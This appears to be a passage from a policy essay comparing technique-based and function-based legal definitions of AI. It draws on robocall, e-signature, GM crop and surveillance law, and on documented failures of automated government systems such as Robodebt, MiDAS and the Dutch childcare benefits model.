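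Disputes about technique would continue, but less would depend on them. A bank that persuaded a court that its regression isn't AI would avoid at most the data check and the model tests, and would still have to answer its customers. The data check can apply to any system that someone fitted to data, whether or not it counts as AI. This would also cover thresholds copied from a regression, because they come from a dataset that somebody can examine.

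The scheme uses the word "testing" too broadly. If a law reserves all testing for learned models, a wrong hand-written rule can go on hurting people until enough of them complain, as happened in Australia's Robodebt programme. An agency can run any program on old cases, compare its flags with what investigators found, and see who the errors would have harmed. This test belongs with the duties that depend on function. Only tests for unintended behaviour need a trigger based on technique or capability.

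Renda and Engler's "third way" is similar. The Act would have a broad definition, and the EU's AI Office would work with each sector's regulators to specify which techniques and applications count as high-risk in a given context. The office could, for instance, set different requirements for a regression used in benefits and a neural network used in medicine. The drawback is that an office, rather than a parliament, would make many of these decisions. Ojanen criticises the Act for already leaving too many political choices to private standards bodies. Renda and Engler wanted the AI Office to take over some of that work in the open, with outside experts and regular consultation, which would at least give the public a body it could challenge.

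## What other fields of law learned from naming a technology

The main AI laws are too new to show whether a broad definition of AI lasts longer than a narrow one. Lawmakers in other fields faced the same choice decades ago, and technology has changed a lot since. Laws on robocalls, electronic signatures, genetically modified crops and police surveillance each offer something like a *natural experiment*, in which definitions varied without a researcher controlling them. The evidence is imperfect because nobody assigned definitions to countries at random, and people are more likely to remember laws that aged badly than laws that worked. But these histories do show how scope clauses fail, who bears the consequences, and how long repairs take.

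### A robocall law tied to a number generator

The US Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991, when many Americans were furious about telemarketing. Without the called person's consent, the act bans certain calls to mobile phones, emergency lines and hospital rooms that use an autodialer or an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The penalty is up to $1,500 per call. Shanor explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that Congress defined an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce the numbers to be called, "using a random or sequential number generator", and can dial them.

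The definition fit the machines of the time. A marketer without a list of customers could have a machine dial every number in a block, starting with 555-0100, then 555-0101. The calls would reach hospital wards and emergency lines, and could tie up several lines of one business at once.

Marketers then acquired databases. A *predictive dialer* works through a stored list of real people and times its calls so that someone answers as a sales agent becomes free. These calls can annoy people just as much, but the dialer needs no number generator. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the act, began treating predictive dialers as autodialers in 2003, and the courts later disagreed about whether it could.

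*Facebook v. Duguid* settled the question. Noah Duguid kept getting text messages warning that someone had tried to log in to his Facebook account, although he had never had one. Facebook's system sent them automatically to stored numbers. Duguid argued that the phrase about the number generator applied only to "produce" and not to "store", since it makes little sense to store numbers with a number generator. On his reading, any equipment that stored and dialled numbers would be an autodialer.

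In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that a phrase at the end of a list ordinarily modifies the whole list. She also worried that Duguid's reading would cover "virtually all modern cell phones". Someone whose phone sent ten automatic replies without the recipients' consent might then have faced penalties of up to $15,000.

The ruling left a large gap. A company can use data to choose whom to call and software to call them without triggering the autodialer ban, as long as the software generates no random or sequential numbers. The do-not-call rules and the ban on artificial and recorded voices still apply. Sotomayor accepted that the number generator might be "senescent", but held that updating the act was a job for Congress.

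Congress has found that difficult. Within weeks, leading lawmakers from both parties said they would be "closely following the impact" of the ruling, according to Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021). In January 2024 Representative Frank Pallone introduced a bill to replace the autodialer category with a wider one, "robocalls". Venable's *New Bill to Modernize the TCPA Would Significantly Expand Potential Liability* explains that the bill would have covered equipment that contacts stored numbers. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Do Not Disturb Act* (2024).

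Senator Dick Durbin and five colleagues tried again in April 2026 with the *Protecting American Consumers from Robocalls Act* (2026), which went to committee. The text in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) adds "or a list of telephone numbers" after the mention of the number generator. It also requires that the equipment dial numbers "successively without human intervention", presumably to exclude ordinary phones. But a call centre could pay someone to click a button before each call, much as an agency can have an official sign off on whatever its software recommends.

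It is hard to tell how much harm the gap has done. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) puts the number of robocalls to US consumers in 2024 at nearly 52.8 billion, but that total counts all robocalls, including ones the act never banned and fraudulent calls from people who would ignore any definition.

The other half of the same ban has held up much better. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers AI-generated voices (Dori, 2024, *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*). The restriction applies even if a live agent controls the voice. Congress didn't have to amend the 1991 act, because it had described what the person answering the phone hears rather than how a machine produces it. The ruling is less secure than it looks, though, because in 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not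 follow the FCC's readings of the act.

### Florida's broader wording

Florida tried a function test for the same problem. In 2021 its legislature banned sales calls and texts without prior written consent if they involved "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers". The wording does not mention a number generator, so it covers a predictive dialer.

It also covers much else. For example, it applies when a furniture shop's software picks out customers who haven't bought anything for a year and an employee texts each of them by hand, because the software selected the numbers. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2023) cites a count, published that December, of at least 100 class actions since July 2021.

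Two years later, the legislature narrowed the law by changing "selection or dialing" to "selection and dialing", so it no longer covers the furniture shop. The legislature also limited the ban to unsolicited calls. Before seeking damages over texts, people must now reply "STOP" and wait 15 days to see whether the texts continue. According to the National Law Review, the governor signed the changes on 25 May 2023, and they applied even to pending class actions that no court had yet certified.

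Florida's experience complicates the case for function tests. The law's broad wording worked as its drafters intended, but the lawsuits that followed made it politically hard to keep. Much of that difficulty came from letting private plaintiffs sue for at least $500 per violation. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's AI act, so equally broad wording there would probably produce less litigation and less pressure to narrow the law. Florida changed its remedies along with its definition, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

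### Utah picks a cryptographic method

In the early 1990s, it was unclear whether courts would accept electronic signatures. Utah addressed this in February 1995 with a statute that Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world* described as the first comprehensive one of its kind. The law committed the state to one method, asymmetric cryptography, in which a signer uses a private key to sign and others use a public key to check the signature.

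In a toy version, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. A computer first condenses the document into a number, say 4.

to sign: 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33

to check: 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33

The signature is 16. Anyone can do the second sum, and a result of 4 shows that the signer held the private key and that the document has not changed. With a number as small as 33, anyone could also work out the private key, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

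The arithmetic behind a digital signature can't show whose key was used, so Utah's law relied on *certification authorities*, trusted bodies that check a person's identity and vouch for their public key. When the legislature chose a cryptographic method, it also chose an industry to support it, with licences and liability rules. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* asked whether the market had a flaw that only licensing could fix, and whether legislation should endorse the method or be "technology neutral".

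Other governments admired the law at first. By 1996 several, including Oregon, Washington, Chile and Germany, had used it as a model or were doing so. But most people who made contracts online preferred to type their names or click a button marked "I agree", which is far weaker evidence than a digital signature but takes almost no effort.

Later laws accepted all of these. The test in a 1996 United Nations model law was whether a method identified the signer and was as reliable as the purpose required. In 2000 the US Congress passed the E-Sign Act, which prevents states from giving one signature technology a higher legal status than others. Utah itself adopted a uniform state law that year. The Utah Legislature defines an electronic signature as a "sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to or logically associates with a record, intending to sign it.

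Utah repealed its 1995 law in 2006 through *S.B. 20*. The National Notary Association's *Senate Bill 20* says the state did so because the law conflicted with the technology-neutral laws of 2000 and because digital signatures had never been widely used in Utah. Notaries could still use them, because a neutral law permits the method without requiring it.

The repeal also removed an early function test that had nothing to do with cryptography. Utah had allowed people to appear before a notary by videoconference or any other means as reliable as meeting face to face.

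The neutral definition has needed little attention since, and it covers signatures drawn with a finger on a phone, which hardly anyone was making in 2000. Its weakness is that it doesn't distinguish reliable signatures from unreliable ones. A click is a signature if the right person clicked, but a company may have trouble proving who did. Under EU law, no court may reject a signature merely because it is electronic, but only a "qualified" signature, which meets detailed technical standards, automatically has the same effect as a handwritten one. The basic rule is neutral and the extra legal benefit depends on technique, which is much the same way that separate triggers for separate AI duties would work.

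### Crops: the method or the plant

Plant breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, grown the survivors and kept the few with useful mutations. Since the 1980s they have also been able to insert genes from other species. Gene editing, which spread after 2012 with a tool called CRISPR, lets them change a chosen spot in a plant's DNA. The change can be as small as a single letter and need not leave foreign material behind.

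The EU regulates crops mainly by how they are made. Its 2001 directive defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally". It exempts mutagenesis, the older practice of causing mutations. When gene editing arrived, a French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and several other groups went to court over whether the exemption also covered newer ways of causing mutations.

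The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 that the exemption covers only methods with a long record of safe use. Under the ruling, edited plants are GMOs and need the same risk assessment, authorisation, labelling and tracing as plants with inserted genes. The judges relied on a recital about conventional use and safety records, and on the precautionary principle, which favours acting before anyone has proved a danger. They also noted that the new methods can produce modified varieties much faster and in much greater numbers than random mutation.

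This ruling is relevant to the dispute over logistic regression, in which the European Commission counts a method's long use in its favour and ICCL objects. The crops case shows that the Court is willing to consider a method's age. But the law in that case had a recital that mentioned conventional use, and recital 12 of the AI Act contains nothing similar.

Canada's food inspection agency reviews any "plant with novel traits", meaning one with a trait that is new to the crop in Canada and could affect the environment, however the plant was made. In the 1990s, breeders used chemical mutation to make an oilseed rape that tolerates certain herbicides, and Canada reviewed it as it would have reviewed a plant with an inserted gene. In Europe, such a plant falls under the exemption. The table compares three ways of making the herbicide-tolerant plant, along with an edited lettuce that browns more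 slowly.

| Plant | EU since 2018 | EU under the law agreed in 2025 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant rape, chemical mutation | Exempt | Exempt | Reviewed if the trait is new |
| Herbicide-tolerant rape, gene editing | GMO rules | GMO rules | Reviewed if the trait is new |
| Herbicide-tolerant rape, inserted gene | GMO rules | GMO rules | Reviewed if the trait is new |
| Slow-browning lettuce, gene editing | GMO rules | Mostly exempt | Probably no environmental review |

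In principle, a gene-edited plant and a plant whose DNA changed by chance could contain exactly the same mutation. The EU's network of GMO laboratories warned in 2019 that tests may detect a small change in DNA without revealing whether gene editing or chance produced it. An inspector would have to check the breeder's records to find out. The same problem arises when statisticians take thresholds from a regression and a programmer writes them as rules, because the rules may not show where the thresholds came from.

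The Commission concluded in 2021 that the GMO rules were no longer suitable for some of the new methods, and proposed a replacement in 2023. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2025. The deal creates a category with lighter rules for edited plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. The Commission's proposal tested for this partly by counting genetic changes, with a limit of 20. Plants in this category are exempt from most GMO rules, but their seed needs a label. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide stay under the stricter rules. Under the proposal, the law would apply two years after it enters into force, so breeders who want to grow edited crops in December 2026 still have to follow the 2018 ruling.

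The new scheme is a compromise between the two approaches. Whether a plant qualifies for the scheme still depends on the breeder's technique, but regulators decide how strictly to treat it based on the resulting plant and its trait.

Canada's test also has drawbacks. "Novel" is vague, and in most cases the developer decides whether a plant meets the test, much as providers assess their own systems under Article 6(3) of the AI Act. Breeders who use only traditional crossing can also face a review. The comparison doesn't show which approach keeps people safer, because neither place has had a health disaster that tested its approach. It does show that a process test can treat identical products differently, and that the EU took more than seven years after its Court's ruling to agree on a change.

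### Surveillance and the case for naming technologies

The law professor Paul Ohm made the best-known argument for naming technologies in "The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws" (*Texas Law Review*, 2010). Legislators writing a surveillance law weigh privacy against police needs with the technology they know in mind. If the wording is neutral, later officials can, without a new vote, apply the same balance to a technology with very different consequences. A law that names its technology eventually becomes outdated, and someone then has to ask the legislature for a new one, which reopens the debate in public. Ojanen draws on Ohm to suggest that specific rules can serve democracy better than neutral ones, and mentions sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, as another way to make them reconsider it.

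In American law, a *pen register* was a device that recorded the numbers somebody dialled. Under a 1986 statute, investigators could get a court order to use one just by certifying that the information was likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. Congress set that low standard for lists of phone numbers. In 2001 the Patriot Act rewrote the definition to cover any "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". The same standard then applied to the addresses on emails and other internet traffic, which can reveal much more about someone's life. Congress voted on that extension, though in a hurry, and the technology-neutral wording has since applied to each new kind of traffic without another vote.

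Email shows the limits of Ohm's argument, because an outdated law can prompt legislators to revisit it but doesn't guarantee that they will. Another part of the 1986 legislation required a warrant for messages that a provider had stored for up to 180 days but let investigators get older ones more easily. Storage was expensive then, and a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Once people began keeping decades of email online, the rule made little sense. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for older messages too. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to fix the statute, but the Senate never passed the bill.

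Whether lawmakers fix a badly drawn definition seems to depend on who it hurts. The EU's ruling on gene editing put costs on seed companies and plant scientists, who are organised and know what they lost. They lobbied, and the Commission had a proposal ready within five years. Florida's broad wording hurt businesses, and the legislature narrowed it within two years. The gap in the federal robocall law hurts people who get unwanted calls, each of whom loses a few minutes per call, and bills to close it have so far failed. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but if the pattern holds, it undermines Ohm's argument when applied to AI laws that protect benefit claimants or job applicants. Companies would quickly lobby to change a law that covers too much, but the people missed by a law that covers too little may never learn that software was involved.

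Ohm was also writing mainly about limits on the state. Surveillance statutes often give the police a power and restrict it in the same text, so wider wording can reduce privacy, whereas in an AI law it usually means that more people get a notice or an appeal. Someone could accept Ohm's argument about pen registers and still want a technology-neutral definition of automated decisions.

### Seven meanings of "neutral"

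Both sides in the dispute over the EU's definition of AI called their own version technology-neutral. The phrase had been common in EU policy for decades by then. Reed (2007) traces it in EU legislative documents to a July 1998 text on protecting children from harmful online content, and finds it in almost every later proposal on information technology.

The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops distinguished seven meanings of "technological neutrality" that people had confused, and sorted them into three groups. Craig sets out his classification in *Technological Neutrality*, a chapter on Canadian copyright law.

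| Group | What "neutral" means | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the rule | Regulate functions and effects, and leave the means alone | Flagging a claimant triggers the duties, whichever program does it |
| Purpose of the rule | Give equivalent results offline and online | A claimant chosen by software gets the same protection as one chosen by a clerk |
| Consequences | Do not favour one technology over another | The regression and the neural network are equally easy to use lawfully |
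| Consequences | Do not hamper the development of technology | New kinds of model may get lighter rules |
| Drafting | Write laws that last as technology changes | The scope clause still makes sense in 20 years |
| Drafting | Keep the statute stable and put technical detail in lower-level rules | Parliament names benefits decisions, and a regulator specifies tests for neural networks |
| Drafting | Write laws that people can understand | Agency staff can tell whether they are covered without asking a statistician |

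These meanings can conflict. Colorado's draft duty to explain adverse outcomes is neutral in that it regulates effects, but its consequences are not neutral because it favours techniques that are easy to explain. Grady wanted equal treatment for systems with and without AI, while Bryson wanted equal treatment for everyone refused a loan, and both can fairly call their position neutral. Craig adds that none of Koops's meanings requires identical treatment, because ignoring a technical difference can produce unequal results.

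Judges also disagree about what "neutrality" means. In *Robertson v Thomson* (2006), a newspaper had put its past articles into a database. Canada's Supreme Court had to decide whether this reproduced the newspaper, which the publisher was allowed to do, or the individual articles, some of which belonged to freelance writers. All nine judges endorsed "media neutrality", but they split five to four. The majority took it to mean that authors keep their rights when the medium changes. The minority compared the database to a stack of old newspapers on a shelf and thought the publisher should be free to build one. A statute that only states a principle of neutrality would leave judges with a similar choice.

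In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) favours neutrality only up to a point. He sees a trade-off between wording that lasts and wording that gives people legal certainty now, and Schuett's criteria for definitions contain the same conflict. He argues that the right balance depends on the goal of the rule, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is to interpret the text. He proposes combining abstract and concrete rules at different levels and reviewing them regularly. The annex of techniques in the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had some of these features, since the Commission could have updated it without a new act of Parliament.

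Ohm's argument counts against this kind of updating, because a legislature has no reason to revisit a list that an agency can quietly amend. The AI Act still uses this mechanism for its compute threshold, which the Commission can change by itself. That is sensible for a number that developers overtake every year or two, but it would be harder to defend for deciding which citizens are owed an explanation.

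### What neutrality costs in foresight

Ojanen's 2025 article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* examines whether neutrality prepares the AI Act for risks nobody has seen yet. He finds that the Act is largely neutral in how it ranks risks, because it mostly ranks them by use, but not in its rules for general-purpose models. The main drawback he identifies is weak foresight.

The EU first wrote technology neutrality into law in 2002, for telecommunications. Networks have a clear purpose, carrying messages, and regulators expected competition to show which technology did it best. Ojanen thinks AI is different because it changes the activities it is used for, such as hiring or policing, and can lock in old social patterns by learning them from data. If a regulator waits for the market to choose the best technology, the market may also settle questions of fairness.

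A technology-neutral law typically sets a required result and leaves companies to work out how to achieve it. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own risks, using standards that private bodies write. Providers know most about their systems but have reasons to report fewer risks than they find. The Act also requires them to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks before sale and leaves much of the rest to monitoring afterwards. Ojanen points out that the Act contains no explicit mechanism for forecasting. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight areas the list already covers.

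Such a system might miss some of the harm the benefits software could do. A careful provider would foresee wrong flags and test for them, but it might not foresee that 30 agencies would buy the same model and that one mistake would then affect a family's claims for both housing support and child benefit. No single provider or agency is responsible for looking for that.

Ojanen is right about the gap, but technology neutrality explains only part of it. A law could ignore technique and still require a public body to forecast risks or inspect systems before sale. Legislators chose self-assessment largely because it was cheaper, and they could have made the same choice in a law that named neural networks. The documents he studied all mention neutrality or future-proofing. They show what people hoped the law would do, and most of the high-risk duties haven't taken effect yet.

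A more modest version of his conclusion fits the older histories better. Hildebrandt and a co-author (2013), writing about EU privacy law, argued that technology-neutral law sometimes needs technology-specific law to compensate for it. EU signature law works this way, adding technical standards to a neutral base. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models serve a similar purpose. Utah's law lacked a neutral base, so it provided no fallback when people ignored its chosen method.

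### Where the comparison with AI fails

The EU's definition of AI has a different weakness from the robocall law's. Congress described an old machine, so the law didn't cover newer ones. The EU's definition instead leaves out software that is mostly older and simpler. It uses the word "infers," which describes something nearly all the newest systems do, so they will probably stay covered for a long time. *Duguid* is therefore weak evidence that the EU's definition will expire, and better evidence of what happens to people a definition leaves unprotected after a court has confirmed its limits. The compute thresholds are more like the number generator, since each fixes a technical detail that engineers are actively changing.

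Signature laws offer a benefit, legal recognition of a signature, and Utah's narrow definition failed when people didn't bother to qualify for it. AI laws impose obligations, so a company with a risky system usually wants to stay outside them and will search a narrow definition for ways to do so.

Software companies can also switch to an exempt technique much more easily than seed companies can. A breeder who wants to replace a gene-edited plant with an exempt one has to irradiate thousands of seeds and hope for the right mutation. A programmer can turn a small regression into a list of rules in an afternoon, with identical results. The comparison with crops therefore probably understates how easily organisations could avoid a technique test for AI, though nobody has measured how many would try.

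What a legal definition covers also depends on how courts read it. The US Supreme Court followed the grammar of the robocall law even though this left out the dialers that companies now use. The EU's Court of Justice relied on the purpose of the GMO directive to apply it to a new technique, and in the SCHUFA case it read the GDPR broadly to avoid a gap in protection. That Court will also make the final decisions on how to interpret the AI Act. If it reads "infers" as broadly, banks that rely on the Commission's sentence about logistic regression may find that the Act covers their models. It would be harder for the Court to include hand-written rules, because recital 12 expressly excludes them.

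## Documented harm from simple automated systems

Programs built from hand-written rules, which recital 12 of the EU's AI Act excludes from its definition of AI, have caused some of the best-documented failures of government software. The most fully documented is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits.

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, which they reported themselves. The tax office held the yearly totals that employers had reported. Robodebt's software compared the two and prompted people to explain any difference. If somebody didn't reply, or couldn't prove their fortnightly earnings, the welfare department spread the employer's total evenly over the period of employment and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income. When that was higher than the income they had reported,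 the department demanded money back.

### How averaging creates a debt

In an invented example, a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims the benefit from January to June while earning nothing. She reports everything correctly and receives $600 for each of 13 fortnights. After the financial year ends, her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000.

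averaged income: $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

benefit due on that income: $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200

apparent overpayment: $600 − $200 = $400 a fortnight

apparent debt: 13 × $400 = $5,200

With the 10 percent penalty that the department added, she gets a demand for $5,720, although she owes nothing.

Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. But people tend to claim benefits when they are earning least, so a yearly average usually overstates their income in those fortnights, and the errors don't cancel out across many claimants. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the royal commission on Robodebt, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging suited students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

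Deanna Amato was one of those students. The *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in the Federal Court of Australia, sets out how the department calculated her debt. She earned $24,811 at a café in the year to June 2012, started full-time study in February 2012, and became eligible for a student payment in March. The department divided her earnings by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave $949.05 a fortnight. It replaced the income she had reported with that figure and calculated a debt of $2,924.28, plus a penalty of $291.10.

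The letters went to an address she had left in 2014. In September 2018 the government took her entire tax refund, $1,709.87, and she found out four months later from her accountant. When officials eventually used her actual earnings, they found she had been overpaid by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid by $486.64 in two others.

### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

Officials had compared welfare and tax records for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described the older process in an overview reprinted on the blog barnoldlaw (2023) in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. Each year, staff picked the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. They used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement.

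Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the averaged figure, sometimes for work done five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact during its pilots, but from September 2016 it sent about 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

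According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that it had acted unlawfully by averaging her income, adding the penalty and taking the refund. Justice Beach (2026) wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that, across the whole scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He approved a further A$475 million in compensation and wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

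People wrote every rule in Robodebt, and its central calculation was a division to get an average, so the scheme falls outside the AI Act's definition and the US memo M-25-21. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said it "was not technically an AI system". Among the technique tests discussed so far, the EU's abandoned 2021 annex is one of the few that might have covered Robodebt, if a court had counted an average as a "statistical approach".

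A function test covering public benefits seems to fit Robodebt well, though the department could have contested that too. By the time Amato's file came up, a compliance officer was making the formal decision. The officer ran the calculation at 8.21 one morning, phoned her three minutes later and left a message, and phoned again the next day. Fifty-three minutes after the second call, the officer applied the averaged income, as the department's instructions required when nobody could be reached. If a law covered only decisions made solely by software, the officer's involvement might have put the case outside it.

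The department could also have invoked an exclusion like Colorado's for fraud prevention, because the government had announced Robodebt in a budget package for "enhancing ... fraud prevention and debt recovery". The scope clause in Canada's directive suits this case better, because it covers software that assists an official and would apply whether or not the official had exercised any judgment.

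### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases in October 2013. MiDAS looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. According to the claimants' account, as summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the software sent the person an online questionnaire and treated the conflict as deliberate fraud if no answer came within ten days. They said it also spread earnings evenly across a three-month period, so someone who had worked for only part of that time could appear to have been working while claiming benefits. This is the same averaging error as in Robodebt, over a shorter period, but here claimants were also accused of dishonesty.

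InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that Michigan had confirmed more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false and was still reviewing others. It also gives a 93 percent error rate for findings that no human had reviewed, which people often misquote as the rate for the whole system. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars and that a state audit found the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

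Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to people whose money it had seized, but the number eligible for payment understates how many people MiDAS hurt. According to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people were accused and about 8,100 were eligible, because the settlement covered only seizures from March 2015 onwards.

A technique test would probably have missed MiDAS, because its decisive steps were a comparison and a deadline. A function test for benefit decisions would have covered it, even if the test applied only to decisions made solely by software, since Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) confirms that nobody double-checked its conclusions. But this part of MiDAS was meant to find fraud, so a state that copied Colorado's exclusion could leave people falsely accused of fraud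 without the explanation and appeal it gives people turned down for other reasons.

### Care hours in Arkansas and grades in England

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care the state would pay for. The state then began using an algorithm that sorted people into a fixed set of groups based on nurses' answers to a long questionnaire, and each person's group determined their hours. People with severe disabilities sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to the summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The court upheld a temporary order against the new system.

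Part of the harm came from the design, since two people in the same group could need quite different amounts of help. The code also had mistakes. The litigation revealed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes, so some people got fewer hours than the algorithm's own rules allowed. The programme served thousands of people, but a court order about a few plaintiffs doesn't establish how many of the others lost care they needed.

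The Arkansas program's technique is hard to classify. The finished program was a set of if-then rules, but researchers had derived the groups it sorted people into from statistical studies of how much care people used. Under a technique test, lawyers for the state and the claimants could have spent months arguing about studies done decades earlier. A function test would have covered the software because it helped decide people's access to care.

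England's exam regulator, Ofqual, faced a different problem in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled school exams. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's statisticians expected the estimates to be generous, so they used a model to predict how many of each grade a school should get. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. For each grade, the central calculation was roughly:

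predicted share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade. The model adjusted c by comparing q, the share that national data predicted for this year's pupils from their earlier exams, with p, the same prediction for the recent pupils. The factor r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available. The exam boards then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' rankings.

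Suppose that nobody at a school had earned the top grade in physics in recent years, and that this year's class had earlier results much like those of previous classes. The formula would then predict no top grades for this year's class, so an outstanding pupil could come first and still not get one. In very small classes, pupils received the grades their teachers had given them, because there was too little data for the formula to work.

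The exam boards lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.26 percent, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Nobody can say how many of those changes were wrong, since the pupils never sat the exams. Many of the teachers' grades were probably too high, since they would have put 37.7 percent of results at A or A*, about 10 percentage points above the final share.

The evidence of social bias is also mixed. Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020) reports that the share of pupils with a C or better fell by 10.42 percentage points among the poorest and 8.34 among the best-off. But Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that better-off pupils lost more A and A* grades. The government abandoned the model on 17 August, and Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that pupils received whichever grade was higher.

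Ofqual's model based its predictions on past results, so it would probably count as AI under M-25-21. It is less clear whether it would under EU rules, because the Commission excludes simple predictions based on past averages. A function test that lists education, as both Annex III and Colorado's act do, would apply without anyone having to settle whether the model is AI.

### The garnishee orders and their one learned part

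Revenue NSW collects unpaid fines in New South Wales. It can send a bank a *garnishee order*, which obliges the bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. As the agency automated the process, the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*. Thousands of people found their accounts depleted or empty, and some of those accounts had held only welfare payments.

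The state Ombudsman began looking into the system because of complaints, but the people who complained "didn't even know about it," the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, said in Information Age's *NSW bank raiding AI was unlawful*. Legislation gave the decision to an official, but the software left officials nothing to decide. The NSW Government accepts the Ombudsman's conclusion that the system was therefore unlawful from January 2016 to March 2019. The agency then put a person in charge of approving orders, but the Ombudsman found that its conduct was still "wrong" for three more years because that person didn't get complete information.

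In September 2018 Revenue NSW added a machine-learning model to the program that emptied debtors' accounts. The model compared debtors with 60,000 people already marked as vulnerable, in order to find others who should be spared. A rule that covered only machine learning would have ignored the program until the agency added this safeguard. A regulator might then have examined only the safeguard, for instance by checking whether its training data was representative.

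Many function tests would not have covered the orders either. Colorado's seven areas don't include the collection of fines, and nothing in the EU's Annex III clearly does. Drafters can list only the important decisions they think of, and they could easily overlook a parking fine that takes someone's last $400. Canada's directive avoids this problem by covering administrative decisions generally. The Ombudsman urged agencies to get legal advice on automation "whether that involves Artificial Intelligence or otherwise", according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman tables report "Revenue NSW"*. He later commissioned an inventory of automated systems across the state's government.

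### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is the usual example of harm from a system that did learn. Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud and told to repay thousands of euros (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). The benefits office used a *risk classification model* that had learned from earlier applications and scored new ones by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats the model as central to the scandal.

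Official documents describe a narrower role for the model. It scored applications but didn't stop payments or calculate debts. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. When a parent had asked to change an existing benefit, the office kept paying the old amount until an official had finished the review, and the official's conclusion determined the new amount, according to a report published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2024).

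Dutch law, as the office and the courts then interpreted it, made those debts ruinous. A parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs lost the entire benefit for the year. If a family had received €10,000 and couldn't prove it had paid €200 of its own contribution, the office could demand all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019. Investigators had also stopped payments to hundreds of families because their childminding agency was under suspicion. Many victims came to the office's attention through such group investigations, not through a score.

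The model itself also caused harm. In July 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the office's use of applicants' nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The office shut the model down that month. Unfair selection mattered a great deal because a high score exposed a parent to officials who were quick to suspect fraud, under a law that punished small errors.

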